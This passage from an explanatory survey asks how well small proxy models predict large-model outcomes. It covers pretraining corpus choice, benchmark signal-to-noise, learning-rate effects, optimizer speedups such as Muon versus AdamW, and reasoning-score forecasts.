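The overall success rate is unknown because ideas that work in a small model but fail in a large one often go unpublished. But for the common choice between two text corpora for pretraining, several teams have trained both small and large models and checked how well the results agreed.

### Choosing between two corpora

The broadest count comes from *DataDecide*, a suite of 1,050 models from Ai2 and two universities. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora with three random seeds. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did, and random guessing would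 score 50%.

Experiments on models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% of the compute of the largest ones, identified the right corpus for about 80% of the pairs. Some of the remaining 60 or so pairs probably differed too little to rank reliably, because the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some of the large models.

A ranking of corpora at one model size can't show that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. Eight methods that extrapolate each corpus's trend from several sizes were no more accurate than a single-size ranking for the same compute, even though the extra sizes should help.

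The 80% figure applies to a fairly small increase in scale. The largest DataDecide runs took about $7 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and training Llama 3.1 405B took about 50,000 times as many.

### Which benchmarks mislead?

Benchmarks differ widely around this average. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) explains much of this variation with two quantities. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a benchmark, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score across its last few checkpoints, also divided by its average. If models score between 30% and 36%, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 10.

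The ratio of the two quantities predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither quantity did so alone. The table shows how often comparisons between DataDecide models had the same winner at 150 million parameters as at 1 billion. The last column replaces each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length.

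| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio at 1 billion, usual score | Pairs right, usual score | Pairs right, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 21.0 | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 11.8 | 74% | 95% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 68% | 95% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 23.8 | 60% | 62% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% | 80% |
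| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1.2 | 46% | 77% |

On the usual scores for the two mathematics benchmarks, small models do no better than chance at predicting which corpus will be better for a larger model. The 90% figure for Minerva MATH uses bits per byte at both sizes. It means that small models predict which corpus will make a larger model assign higher probability to correct solutions, not which corpus will make it solve more problems.

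DataDecide used probabilities from small models to predict accuracy at 1 billion parameters. This brought decision accuracy to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, including MBPP, but left it near chance on two mathematics benchmarks, including Minerva MATH. Noise in the large models' mathematics scores may explain part of this difference but not all of it, because MBPP and Minerva MATH have almost the same signal-to-noise ratio.

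The failure on SQuAD is different because its scores clearly separate the large models. Even so, choosing a corpus from the small models' results gives the wrong one about 40% of the time with either measure. The corpora probably rank differently at the two sizes, and if so, a less noisy test would not help.

When noise is the problem, some fixes take little extra compute. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on a 30-benchmark average by 2.4 points. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised it by 2.6 points on that benchmark, even though this made the test shorter.

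### Small models that only guess

Small models' losses can track those of large models across training datasets, even when the small models do no better than guessing. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of the largest models, which used 175 times as much compute. Some small models did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, yet their losses still tracked those of the large models.

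The correlation weakened for the smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest. Their results were still predictive on four of the test sets, but not on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, or on SQuAD, which was also a problem in a separate set of experiments.

These datasets were also easier to tell apart than many of DataDecide's. Six of the ten came from single sources such as Wikipedia, whereas DataDecide includes many versions of the same corpus, filtered slightly differently. In a more demanding test, Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to choose the training examples for a 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data beat random data at every proxy size, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy had a quarter of the large model's compute.

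### When the learning rate picks the winner

All DataDecide models of a given size used the same training settings, whatever the corpus. A developer training a large model would instead tune the settings to its chosen corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a small experiment should predict which corpus is best after that tuning.

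The usual method of comparing datasets by training small models on them is fragile. One experiment used two versions of DCLM, a filtered web corpus, one of which had stricter limits on repetitive text. A 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the original version at one learning rate, but better on the stricter version at a slightly higher rate, even though both rates were ordinary choices.

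A single training step shows how this can happen. Let $\ell$ be the loss on the training data, $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on separate validation text, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of gradient descent changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^\top H\, \nabla \ell$$

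where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The first term measures alignment, or how far the direction that improves the training loss also improves the validation loss. The other measures curvature, which can make a large step overshoot. Suppose corpus A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 10, and corpus B has 0.8 and 2:

| Learning rate | Change in loss, corpus A | Change in loss, corpus B | Better corpus |
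|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0079 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.07 | B |

The order flips at a rate of 0.05. Below that, alignment decides the winner, and alignment changes little with model size.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models at a tiny learning rate. They tested this on 23 data recipes, including different mixtures of sources, quality filters and rules for removing repetition. For each recipe, they tuned the large models by searching over learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step). The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

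At standard learning rates, such as $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, the rank correlation between small models and a tuned 774-million-parameter GPT-2 was below 0.75. It rose above 0.92 for three small architectures at rates below $10^{-4}$. The correlation between the small GPT-2 and a tuned one-billion-parameter Pythia exceeded 0.95 at a tiny learning rate, which Wang and colleagues give as $10^{-5}$ in their introduction but $10^{-6}$ in a figure caption. They recommend rates between the two.

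For roughly bell-shaped scores, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.95 means about 90%, so the tiny rate removes about half of the errors. Because of such errors, choosing a recipe with standard-rate models sometimes left the tuned large model with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

Another measurement supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues summed the alignment term over the small model's first 2,000 training steps. Even at higher learning rates, this sum had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned large model's results, while the correlation for the small model's actual loss fell below 0.4. They also proved that small learning rates preserve the ranking of datasets in wide random-feature models, in which the first layer stays random and only the second is trained.

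A model trained at such a low rate learns very little, so its ranking of corpora mainly reflects how closely each one resembles the validation text. The choice of validation text is therefore crucial. In one comparison, the best recipe contained the most text that a quality filter had marked as poor, probably because the filter gave higher scores to writing like Wikipedia's and the validation text was much broader. The method also improved rankings on most downstream benchmarks, but nobody has tested it on tuned models far above a billion parameters.

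### The shrinking optimizer speedup

Training settings matter just as much when researchers compare optimizers. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, has long been the standard. Muon is a newer alternative that updates each weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient matrix is $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of its independent directions, Muon's update is close to $UV^\top$, which gives every direction equal strength.

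Developers of new optimizers often claimed to halve the training needed. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many had compared their optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's learning rate doubled its speed. At that size, a well-tuned AdamW needed about 1.4 times as many tokens as the best new optimizers to reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, it needed only about 1.1 times as many. Extending the trend, the team predicted that Muon, one of the new optimizers, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

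Whether an optimizer's small-scale advantage holds at larger scale can depend on how its hyperparameters are scaled. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when learning rates were set with maximal update parameterization and weight decay was inversely proportional to the network's width. With a simpler rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

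The loss changes so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly poor setting can therefore cancel the whole speedup. Wen and colleagues tuned Muon carefully up to about 500 million parameters, but for larger models they adjusted only its learning rate. At 1.2 billion parameters, they ran a full search to check their predicted settings for AdamW only. Fixed weight decay may therefore explain much of the decline they saw, though the two teams also used different data and batch sizes.

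Later results count against the prediction that the advantage would vanish. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports speedups of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters for a modified Muon that controls the size of the weight matrices directly instead of through weight decay. At 8 billion parameters, its loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, with manually chosen settings for both. According to *MONA* (2026), the developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters, which shows that Muon works at this size but not how large its advantage is.

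Whether a finding holds at larger scale also depends on what one measures. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of generative models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon kept its advantage per training step at every size, but its steps took longer, which cancelled some or all of the gain in training time. Li, Gai and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) that AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning once there is enough pretraining data, and that this happens with fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. A small experiment that measured only pretraining loss would not show the reversal.

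### Can small models predict reasoning scores?

Reasoning benchmarks are a harder test because small models solve so few of the problems. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025), a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 was erratic and drifted slightly downwards as it trained on more text, while larger models trained on the same data steadily improved.

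The rBridge method scores a small model by its loss on a worked solution written by a frontier model, rather than by the small model's own answers. It gives more weight to tokens to which the frontier model assigned high probability, on the assumption that these matter more to the solution than line breaks or phrasing.

With this score, one-billion-parameter models tracked the results of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks, with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The comparison used checkpoints from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens of training on one data mixture. Small and large models both improve over such a run, so many quantities that change steadily with training would correlate. Predicting which of two datasets produces better reasoning is harder, and there is less evidence on it. rBridge ranked DataDecide's 25 corpora with 80.8% accuracy using models with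 fewer than 100 million parameters, but the benchmarks were science and common-sense questions because mathematics scores at 1.2 billion parameters were too noisy. Koh and colleagues tested transfer to a new dataset at 7 billion parameters only once.

### Smooth losses and missing skills

Developers can forecast pretraining loss very accurately. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers predicted from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Yet small models often show no sign of skills that large ones have. These facts are compatible, partly because of how benchmarks count success. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and each step succeeds independently:

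| Chance of getting one step right | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per step | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Expected number solved out of 500 problems | 0.5 | 14 | 174 |

When the loss falls steadily as models grow, but the number of solved problems stays near zero and then rises sharply, the small model is already improving, and a measure based on probabilities can detect this. This is probably why such measures work for programming benchmarks and HellaSwag.

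Overall loss is also an average over all kinds of text. If one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, learning it might cut the loss on those tokens from 4 to 0.5 but would lower the average by only 0.000035. Even a forecast of overall loss that is accurate to within 0.2% would be too coarse to show whether the model will have that skill.

Small models may lack some skills altogether, as Huang and colleagues' smallest OLMo models did with rare tasks. If a small model doesn't learn a skill from either of two datasets, measuring it differently won't show which dataset would work better for a large model.

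### What transfers so far

The table combines these results with some from earlier sections. "Not shown" includes both failed predictions and cases that nobody can yet test with small models.

| Record | Question put to small models | Evidence from larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers well | What will the final loss of a fixed recipe be? | Marin's forecast was within 0.2% after a 300-fold increase in compute |
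| Transfers well | Which of several very different datasets gives a lower loss? | Similar order at 57 and 760 million parameters on most test sets |
| Transfers well | Which corpus is better for ARC Easy or MMLU? | 89–93% of pairs right from 150 million to 1 billion |
| Under conditions | Which corpus is best after tuning? | Rank correlation above 0.95 at 1 billion, if small models use a tiny learning rate |
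| Under conditions | Which corpus is better for programming? | About 80% of pairs right at 1 billion, if small models' probabilities replace their scores |
| Under conditions | How much faster is a new optimizer? | Steady up to 1.4 billion, if learning rate and weight decay scale correctly |
| Under conditions | Does a change of architecture help? | Canon layers helped Transformers up to 8 billion, but small tasks predicted only the direction |
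| Under conditions | How will reasoning scores rise with more training? | Close predictions at 13 and 32 billion from losses on worked solutions, on one data mixture |
| Not shown | Which corpus gives the best mathematics accuracy? | Near chance at 1 billion |
| Not shown | Will an optimizer's lead survive fine-tuning? | Muon's lead reversed with enough pretraining data |
| Not shown | Which answer format will reinforcement learning favour? | The winner changed between 150 million and 1 billion |
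| Not shown | Which dataset teaches a skill that all the small models lack? | Small models provide nothing to extrapolate |
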